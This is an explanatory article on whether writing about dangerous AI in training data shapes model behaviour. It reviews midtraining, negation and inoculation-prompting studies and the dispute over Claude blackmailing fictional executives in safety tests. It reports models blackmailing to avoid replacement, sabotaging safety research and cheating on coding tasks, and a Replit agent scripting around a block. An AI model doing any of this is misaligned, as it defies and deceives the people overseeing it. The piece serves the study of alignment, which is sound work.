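The researchers also tried out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these had much less effect than the documents written around the test questions. *Special Persona Training* describes a related attempt to train a model on 40,000 short stories about unfailingly kind beings and then tell it that it was one of them. The results were mildly positive, but dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better. Novels may be less effective because most of their words describe plot and scenery. If the same is true of stories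 about villains, *The Terminator* may matter less than an essay that explains point by point why an AI would betray its makers, but these trials used only benevolent characters.

When the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all four, even the one trained on good stories, began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Models trained on good stories also scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

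### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues published OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested the same documents on a more capable model. They started with a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had released the year before. After pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, about 340 million tokens each, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three copies to solve problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, using examples and reinforcement learning.

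On the two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on the good documents did best and the copy trained on the bad ones did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned answer more often than the original models had.

The researchers then ran seven tests in which the model answered in its own words. Some of the tests were based on real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw out deception. The copies trained on good and bad documents did about equally well on five tests. The copy trained on good documents did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the untouched copy on all seven tests, so even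 the documents about misbehaving AI did no visible harm here.

In the most realistic tests, the model worked as an agent on tasks with several steps. Some tasks gave it chances to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly. The copy trained on good documents did best on two of the tests and worst on another.

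OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may draw a model's attention to alignment failures, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training. Tice and colleagues explained their own surprising result in a similar way. The documents may instead have made the model better at recognising safety tests, so that it behaved well only because it was being tested. OpenAI's researchers did not test this possibility.

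The researchers deliberately gave none of the copies safety training, because it could have strengthened or weakened the effect of the documents and made the results harder to interpret. The experiment therefore shows that training in mathematics and coding was enough to override most of the effect, but it does not show what would happen in a finished product.

### How easily later examples override documents

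Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens of midtraining text. To avoid interference from the ordinary training data, they invented a task in which the model decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. They trained some copies on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers that maximise profit. They then trained every copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

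When the researchers set problems in which the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents. The examples had left open which motive to follow, and the documents settled it. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that showed the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% and profit-seeking to 46%, even though the replacements filled only a few dozen pages and the documents ran to 190 million tokens.

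This is reassuring about warnings if post-training covers the situations that matter, since a few clear examples of good conduct might outweigh a great deal of gloomy text. But a few bad examples could outweigh good stories just as easily. Developers also cannot demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation, and where they give no examples, the earlier text may determine how the model behaves. Asking the model about its principles would not reveal the problem, because the copy that had stopped following the charter still recited and endorsed it about as often as before.

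The documents also had less influence when the model learned the task through reinforcement learning. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on examples but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

Descriptions alone had less effect than descriptions combined with examples of AI systems obeying the rules. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the later examples covered only five of them. The charter documents raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed AI systems obeying those two rules with general descriptions. Many public warnings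 are general descriptions, which suggests that they would have less influence than stories of an AI carrying out a betrayal. Baines and colleagues did not test this directly, since their documents were about shipping rather than dangerous AI.

### What one more article would do

The four studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why their results differ.

| Study | Added text | Later training | Most demanding test |
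|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Up to 150 million tokens, three times over, in one block | Several realistic methods, used separately | Tasks with files and code |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of all text (main models) | Examples and preferences, few about loss of control | Two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens, unmixed | Reasoning, without safety training | Multi-step agent tasks |
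| Baines and colleagues | Usually 190 million tokens, with as much ordinary text | Examples of one task, or reinforcement learning | Choosing a ship |

The effect is clearest when the added text is concentrated and introduced late in training, and when the test closely resembles that text. It is weaker after further training and in more realistic tests. OpenAI's model was more capable than the one Tice and colleagues used, but it also had different post-training and reasoned before answering, so its size may not be why the effect faded.

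None of these experiments measures the effect of adding one article to billions of others, which is what someone deciding whether to publish a warning would want to know. An article of 1,500 tokens would make up three billionths of the web text that Tice and colleagues used. The training data for their main model with stories of AI behaving badly included the equivalent of about 3.7 million such articles, written to match the test questions. Before post-training, the share of its answers to those questions that were misaligned rose by six percentage points. If every article contributed equally, each added less than two millionths of a percentage point.

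The effect may not be spread so evenly. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text could influence a model regardless of how much other data it is trained on. An influential article also leads other people to write about the same idea, and the experiments with Pangolin suggest that such paraphrases matter more than repetition. Unlike the bad stories, many warnings explain why the behaviour is wrong, which could change their effect.

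The comparison between ordinary and filtered text comes closest to measuring the total effect. After post-training, the ordinary model's rate of misaligned answers to the article questions was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than the filtered model's, depending on the instructions. But the filter removed much more than warnings. Its list of terms included "transformer", "large language models" and the names of AI companies, so it also discarded tutorials, product news, research papers and even a report on a public meeting about military ethics. Filtering out only the warnings and keeping other writing about AI would give a better estimate of the warnings' effect.

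## Experiments in which the training text says what not to do

Most writing about dangerous AI qualifies what it describes. An author may condemn the behaviour, label a scenario as fiction or give it a 3% chance of happening. People usually take in the qualification along with the description. If a language model learned only the description, even a careful warning could teach it the behaviour that the warning condemns.

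### Stories labelled as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested this with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, the researchers generated a varied set of documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences at the start and end of each document, stating that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model, on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim, including some designed to detect whether it was only repeating the documents.

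| What the model received | How often it asserted the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without disclaimers | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with disclaimers | 88.6% |
| The documents with disclaimers, in a prompt only | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with the denial inside the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

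The disclaimers prevented only about 4% of the rise in belief. Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The researchers found the same pattern in every other model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The model could understand the disclaimers, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents appeared in its prompt. A model answering a question about a document can use the disclaimer to interpret the rest. Training on the document instead makes every word in it more probable, and most of those words are part of the false story.

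Other labels failed too, including ones that marked documents as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to over 97% with every kind of label the researchers tried. Many warnings about AI are also hedged forecasts. A model trained on many articles giving a 3% chance that AI systems will seize power might learn that they will, although the experiment did not include claims of that kind.

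### Wordings that worked better

Some documents also gave the correct version of events, for example that Noah Lyles won the race. This reduced belief in the false claims to 39.9% on average, but belief stayed higher for the more plausible ones.

Putting the denial inside the sentence worked much better. For two of the claims, the researchers wrote new documents that treated the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the other, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied the Holloway claim when it answered freely, but it still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank, apparently because Holloway's name had appeared in training only alongside that word. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry.

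It is less clear whether a more convincing disclaimer would help. *gabeorosan's shortform*, by a pseudonymous forum user, describes a small informal test in which attributing a story to a known fiction author, or quoting an expert who called it false, reduced the model's belief in it more than a plain denial did. gabeorosan later said this was largely because the phrasing differed and the model had learned to disbelieve that one claim.

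### Examples marked as forbidden

Mayne and colleagues also tested labels on examples of bad behaviour. They wrote conversations in which an AI assistant misbehaves, and began each one with a warning that the model should not respond like this. After training on these conversations, one Qwen model with 30 billion parameters misbehaved about as often as a copy trained on them without the warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training examples, and it did not appear in every model.

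The warnings had some benefit. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* points out that models trained with them misbehaved less than models trained on unlabelled bad conversations, but more than models trained on good ones.

Unlike most public warnings, these documents contain verbatim examples of the misbehaviour. Some public writing about AI also includes such examples. Anthropic, for instance, published an extract in which a model plans to lie about its goals, and the press reproduced it.

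### Why models lose the denial

A model does not have to believe the claim to predict the documents well, so the need to predict them cannot explain why it believes the claim. Mayne and colleagues showed this in the first stage of a two-stage experiment, using a claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on the documents with repeated disclaimers, along with answers to 150 questions. The answers either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to deny the claim in conversation, and its prediction error on similar documents it had not seen still fell from 2.00 to 1.12, exactly as it did without the extra answers.

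In the second stage, the researchers removed the extra answers and continued training on the documents alone. The model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. The researchers conclude that training is biased towards solutions in which the claim is true, so a model drifts towards them unless something prevents it. They do not explain where the bias comes from.

### Does this happen in ordinary pretraining?

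Some readers of the paper objected that models know Harry Potter is fictional. If models always ignored labels, they would have learned from the novels that Hogwarts is a real school. One reader suggested that the variety of ordinary pretraining text prevents this. A model that always named Sheeran as the Olympic champion would do badly at predicting the many articles that name Lyles, so it has to learn when each answer fits. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim removes most of that pressure.

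Mayne and colleagues replied that much text plainly describes Harry Potter as a character in books and films, which is closer to a denial within the sentence than to a disclaimer. When they had trained models on equal numbers of documents affirming a claim and denying it within the sentence, the models tended to reject the more outlandish claims. Models can also use their wider knowledge to recognise fiction. One of the researchers trained a model on documents about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, and the model's answers often described the earthquake and then dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film.

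Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example, because publishers often leave the text online with a notice at the top. In rough early tests, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. This may have another cause, since the training data probably also includes copies without the notice and news reports about the findings.

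The experiments may also exaggerate the effect by training models that have already gone through post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained a finished Qwen model on synthetic documents about an AI with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. The probability the model gave that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents had nothing to do with him. When the researchers instead trained the version that had not gone through post-training and added the resulting changes to the finished model, the figure was 25%. Late training on synthetic documents can evidently make a model worse at telling fact from fiction, even on unrelated subjects.

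But this blurring probably explains only part of the effect. Nutter and colleagues also tested their method on five false claims from *Negation Neglect*. It implanted the claims almost as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning did (82 versus 93 on a 100-point scale) while avoiding most of the blurring. So a model can come to believe a particular false claim without losing its general sense of what is real.

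There is also direct evidence that pretraining alone does not always teach a model to handle "not". *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models' internal activity on statements about which country a city is in. In two models that had only been pretrained, the signal that separated true statements from false ones was reversed for negated statements (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). It seems to have tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. Later fine-tuning corrected this, but two other pretrained models already classified the negated statements perfectly.

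The Harry Potter objection makes it unlikely that models routinely believe whatever a disclaimer denies, but it is weaker for forecasts of what AI will do. Thousands of articles state who won a race in 2024, whereas nobody can yet report how AI systems will behave in 2030, so there is less text to correct a model that has learned the forecasts without their hedges. Settling the question would require pretraining a model on data with falsehoods, labelled as false, scattered through it, which would be expensive.

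### Telling a model that it may cheat

The instructions a model receives during training can also change what it learns from its own behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a pretrained model hints on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it tried to sabotage the work.

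Nobody had trained the model to do any of this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broader misbehaviour. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned in programming work.

The researchers also varied the instructions given with the tasks. When the instructions strictly forbade cheating and the model learned to cheat anyway, the wider misbehaviour increased. When they described cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell sharply. Describing cheating as acceptable in this way is called inoculation prompting, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses it in training Claude.

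The ban did harm only because the scoring rewarded the model for breaking it. If the developers could have detected every case of cheating and given it a low score, the model would have had no reason to learn to cheat, with or without a ban. Permission is useful as a precaution against cheating that developers fail to notice.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Copies that learned to cheat with permission were about as well behaved in other respects as copies that never learned to cheat. But Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, saw no clear benefit when they tried six versions of the instructions on a 7-billion-parameter model in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In two of the tests,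 misbehaviour was highest with the versions that permitted or encouraged cheating. However, they trained only one model per version, and cheating did not consistently lead to wider misbehaviour across their experiments.

### Why the meaning of an act matters

Someone hired to test a company's locks by breaking in learns the same skills as a burglar, but does not learn to be a criminal. Something similar may happen in models. If a model cheats after being told not to, the training rewards disobedience as well as cheating, and disobedience can spread to many other situations. If the model has permission to cheat, the same act is compatible with being a helpful assistant who does what the instructions allow.

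Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these alone learned both habits. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction had largely prevented it from learning to answer in Spanish.

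They explain this in terms of surprise. If a model gives the next word in its training text a probability p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The increase is proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, about a tenth as large. The instruction has already made the model speak Spanish, so training has little left to change.

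The instruction has to describe the behaviour for this to work. In another test, Tan and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws, which also causes emergent misalignment. Telling the model that it was malicious and evil almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, as did telling it that its code often contained subtle errors. A similar instruction that mentioned code but not errors did not help. The models still wrote flawed code without the instruction, so the instruction prevented only the spread to other behaviour.

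*Negation Neglect* seems to conflict with these results, because the text around the bad material had little effect in that study. This may partly be because disclaimers and permissions limit how far a behaviour spreads without preventing a model from learning the behaviour in the examples. That would explain why Mayne and colleagues found the strongest effects on questions close to their training text. But it can't explain the Spanish experiment, where the instruction suppressed the habit it described.

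Another explanation is that a model learns a false claim when it cannot predict the claim from earlier text. In *Negation Neglect*, the model was trained to predict the disclaimers too, so it still had to learn the claim from somewhere in the document. In a brief unpublished follow-up, Mayne and colleagues described the claim in a prompt that the model was not trained to predict, then trained it on the full document as before. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, because the prompt had already supplied the information it needed to predict the claim.

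Framing also affects how misaligned a model becomes when it is trained on false facts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on the same false outcome. Telling the model to give the false answer and never admit that it was false led to wider misalignment. Describing a coherent world in which the outcome had happened produced a different degree of misalignment.

### Permission taught in advance

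If permission works when given as an instruction, a developer might hope to teach it earlier, through documents. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model adopted this view, defending reward hacking in debates and approving of its own cheating.

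When the model trained on the documents then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on them. Its scores on a combined measure of misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already taught the model to associate cheating with broader bad character, and that the documents meant to break this association strengthened it. A different set of documents created a new association by linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, and models that learned to cheat also began to reason about ethics that way. Warnings about AI may be one source of the original association, since they often present small deceptions as a sign of worse to come, but the researchers did not trace its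 origin. They tested only one model, with far less text than a developer could use.

### Wording a warning

If an author expects models to train on an article, the safest wording judges the behaviour in the same sentence that mentions it and describes what should happen instead. "The assistant reported the error and did not hide it" is better than a long account of an assistant hiding an error under a notice that this is wrong. A full transcript of misbehaviour below a disclaimer is probably the riskiest form. These changes take little effort, though rewording a single article will probably make very little difference.

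Developers can do more than public authors because they control the training. They could rewrite labelled examples, or include a transcript in the model's context without training the model to predict it. The results on inoculation prompting don't justify public authors writing that cheating is acceptable. Permission to cheat worked when it accompanied the cheating itself, but Jose and Stastny found that general text in favour of cheating made matters worse.

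People also respond to the meaning of what they do. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that changing how somebody sees an act can limit its effect on their character, as inoculation prompting does for models. The comparison between people and models is weaker for false stories. Repetition can make a claim seem truer to people, but Mayne and colleagues read the psychological research as showing that clear labels cancel this effect, at least in the short term. Labels do not always remove a falsehood's influence on people, as Clark and Lewandowsky found with their deepfaked confession, but they usually work far better than the disclaimers in *Negation Neglect* did on models.

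A model given a warning in its prompt behaves more like a human reader, as the 15.3% figure suggests, but it can still miss a simple "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, depending on the model, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", such as "Madrid". The researchers found that models handle the "not" by suppressing the original answer, whereas people use that answer to work out what to exclude. When the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer.

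## A released model: the dispute over why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Researchers trained or retrained the models in those experiments to study them. In May 2026 Anthropic used the same theory to explain why Claude, a model it had already released, had blackmailed fictional people in safety tests. The company traced the behaviour to writing that portrays AI as evil. Many readers took the announcement as proof that people who warn about AI had caused the problem, which goes well beyond what Anthropic's experiments can show.

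### The test

Claude handles email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*). Claude learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude can accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair unless the executive backs down.

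Anthropic reported the behaviour in May 2025, in a 120-page safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. News outlets covered it within days, including Semafor in *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted headlines saying the model "will scheme", and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Anthropic later found similar behaviour in models from many developers. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Rates vary widely between versions of the test and stages of training, so percentages can be safely compared only within the same experiment.

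Anthropic made the test dramatic on purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The test was therefore itself a warning, and it added to the existing text about an AI that will do anything to avoid being shut down. The text it added cannot have caused the behaviour in Anthropic's follow-up research, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because both models had finished pretraining before the company published its study of the test. Later models have presumably trained on much of it.

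### Anthropic's explanation

Vermes's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* quotes in full a post on X in which Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Elon Musk replied "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Musk then added "Maybe me too".

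In *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind the post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Most of their work is instead about whether the behaviour came from pretraining or from something Anthropic did afterwards.

They started with three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model acts as an agent, using software tools to read and send email.

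To check, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model. If the safety training had been encouraging misbehaviour, misbehaviour should have risen, but it fell slightly and then levelled off. In another experiment, the researchers took training exercises in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions. The tools were no use for the requests, but models trained on the modified exercises improved faster on the blackmail test and similar ones, as one would expect if the old exercises had been too narrow.

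The second hypothesis has had a weaker test. The scaled-down run focused on safety data, and the main reinforcement learning experiments used only exercises aimed at harmlessness. Neither could show much about whether long training on hard tasks that reward only success makes a model more ruthless.

### Other names and better stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by doing what it predicts an AI character would do. In a related test that gives the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name. Post-training had apparently taught good behaviour partly as a trait of the Claude character, so the model applied it less consistently under another name.

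This may also matter for the blackmail test, since the assistant is called Alex in the version in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). But the experiment with names does not show who the model imitates when it stops acting as Claude. As Alex, it might be imitating a computer in a film or a cornered office worker.

The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions about how AI characters behave. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. After some ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. With a larger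 collection of such stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Some of the stories were meant to show an AI with good "mental health", for example by describing how it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure why, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work equally well.

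The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, and models that started out better behaved kept their lead. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's experiment, in which similar documents made little difference after training in mathematics and coding. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the stories also encouraged, so it was an easier test of whether the stories' effect would last.

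### Pretraining in general, or stories about evil AI?

These results are good evidence that pretraining shaped the behaviour. Anthropic also claimed in a post on X that the source was writing about evil AI in particular. The experiments do not test this, because they added stories about AI behaving well without removing those about evil AI. The added stories could help whether the model had learned blackmail from science fiction, crime novels or news reports about human blackmailers. The comparison model in the story experiment was given no extra text, so stories about admirable people might also have worked.

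Critics on an online forum also objected that stories were not the best remedy. The following figures are averages for Claude Sonnet 4 over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
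| More examples of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user could gain something by breaking the rules, and the AI only gives advice. The quality of that advice mattered, because misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

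The critics argued that if training on sensible advice to other people cures the problem, evil-AI stories have little to do with it. Defenders of Anthropic replied that the cause of a behaviour and its best remedy are separate matters. They said later training could have more influence than pretraining and still not have prevented blackmail in Claude 4, because it did not cover such situations. That reply seems right, but it defends only the general claim about pretraining, while the critics were objecting to the specific claim about evil-AI stories.

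The best evidence for the specific claim comes from another source, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The paper argues that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips".

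An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal, so the model must have got it from text about dangerous AI, quite possibly from warnings. But the researchers had written the start of the answer themselves, in the voice of a villain. The answer therefore shows that a model can draw on such text to play a villain when given the role. The blackmail test raises the harder question of whether a model would take on that role unprompted.

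### People under pressure, and a plot that points one way

Imitating human characters could account for much of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues give examples of assistants talking as if they were people, including a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. A model imitating an employee who fears dismissal and knows the boss's secret would not need stories about machines to resort to blackmail.

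Anthropic's research on emotion concepts fits this explanation. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded which patterns of activity inside the model went with each emotion. In the blackmail test, the pattern for desperation appeared as the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again, more strongly, as it considered how little time it had left and decided on blackmail.

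The researchers could also strengthen or weaken these patterns. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised the rate and strengthening the calm pattern lowered it, so the patterns helped cause the behaviour. When the anger pattern was strong, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

Anthropic found that the model inherits these patterns from pretraining and uses the same ones for other characters as for itself. This is evidence that the patterns come from human writing in general, though it does not rule out science fiction. The model may have learned from stories about computers pleading for their lives that an AI facing replacement is a desperate character.

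Another rival explanation is that the plot is contrived. A story has little reason to include a secret affair, a deadline and a culprit who controls the replacement unless somebody is going to use them. A model trained to continue text plausibly might therefore supply the blackmail whoever the main character is. Kutasov and colleagues partly accept this, since their account has the model reading the prompt as drama, but they would add that the model's expectations about AI characters determine what happens next. Having the model continue the same plot with a human employee in the AI's place would help to separate the two explanations. If the employee turned to blackmail as often as the AI, stories about evil machines could hardly be the main cause.

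A capable system could also arrive at blackmail by itself, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay in operation and gather power, an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence. The reasoning the model writes before it acts suggests this possibility. In a sample from Kutasov and colleagues, the instructions had given the model the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it could not do so after being shut down, and that the affair was its most effective leverage.

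But seeing that blackmail would work is different from being willing to do it. After training on the advice to users, the model still listed blackmail as its first option, but then rejected it and concluded that it should accept a legitimate decision by the company. If stories matter, they would affect the model's willingness. The sample of reasoning is compatible with that too, since machines in fiction also tend to justify themselves by their mission.

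### Whether to keep descriptions of threats private

If text about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous, one response is to publish less of it. A commentator proposed this in early 2025, after Hu and colleagues had shown that training on documents about reward hacking could increase it. Anyone who thought of a new way for an AI system to do harm by its own choice would tell only the people able to guard against it. The purpose is to keep the idea out of training data, not to hide it from criminals. A milder version would put such discussions behind a login, where programs that collect training text are less likely to reach them.

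The same commentator saw serious drawbacks to private discussion. Researchers outside the main laboratories would not learn which risks most needed work, and people on public forums could no longer catch mistakes or add ideas. There was also less reason to worry, since Hu and colleagues had used far more text than a small group could write about one threat, and ordinary post-training had removed most of the effect. The commentator recommended privacy only for threats that are new, hard to think of or exceptionally terrible, and open discussion for everything else.

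AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* rejects even the worry behind the proposal. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers, and some readers had warned that publishing such scenarios might make them come true. The group replied that post-training influences a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly acts like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. It even seems to share the company's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet and most fictional robots care less about animals.

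The group is more worried about training on hard problems, which it expects to grow in importance. It cites an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after being told not to. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change. The group thinks training that rewards success had made the agent treat the instruction as an obstacle, and that it did not need to learn this from villains in stories.

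One reader of the post replied that a model may still fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is far enough from anything in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues later gave almost exactly this explanation for the blackmail. But their figures also support the AI Futures Project's view, because 3 million tokens of later training, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, nearly eliminated the behaviour. Later training seems to override pretraining in the situations it covers. The disagreement is about how many situations it will fail to cover, and nobody can list those in advance.

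The AI Futures Project also says that anything it writes adds very little to the training data, and it expects the good another scenario does by making people think ahead to far outweigh the harm it does through that data. This argument is convincing for a single author but less so for a whole genre. The group mentions an expert who was more concerned about texts that describe a particular AI model, because that model's successors might identify with it.

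The blackmail test is a text of that sort, and the press retold it with Claude's name attached. If such coverage had a strong effect, newer Claude models might be expected to blackmail more. Yet Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail completely in this test. This record can't isolate the effect of the coverage, because Anthropic had improved its safety training in the meantime and had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. In less familiar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Still, better training was enough to outweigh any effect of the coverage in the tested situation.

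### Who is responsible for the training data

Many people read Anthropic's post as an accusation. Vermes asked why the company could not take responsibility for its model instead of blaming "the sum output of humankind". Others complained that the theory shifts blame from the firms that build AI to the people who criticise them, and pressures the critics to keep quiet. Most of the novelists and researchers concerned had no idea anyone would train an AI on their work, whereas a company that knows what is in its data and believes some of it is harmful has chosen to use it.

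The complaint is fairer as a criticism of the post on X than of the research. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure to a gap in Anthropic's safety training and describe how the company worked to close it. They do not ask anyone to stop writing. But the post reached far more people, and it named the internet in its first sentence about the cause.

Some of the suspicion went back to January 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and elsewhere suggested that science fiction about rebellious AIs might lead real ones to rebel. The essay does not connect the two passages, but readers who did concluded that Amodei was accusing pessimists of corrupting the training data. He criticized what he called doomerism because sensational voices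 had provoked a political backlash. A belief in doom could also fulfil itself by persuading careful people to leave the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, still objected to the passage on doomerism, saying that Amodei was attacking people for speaking too plainly.

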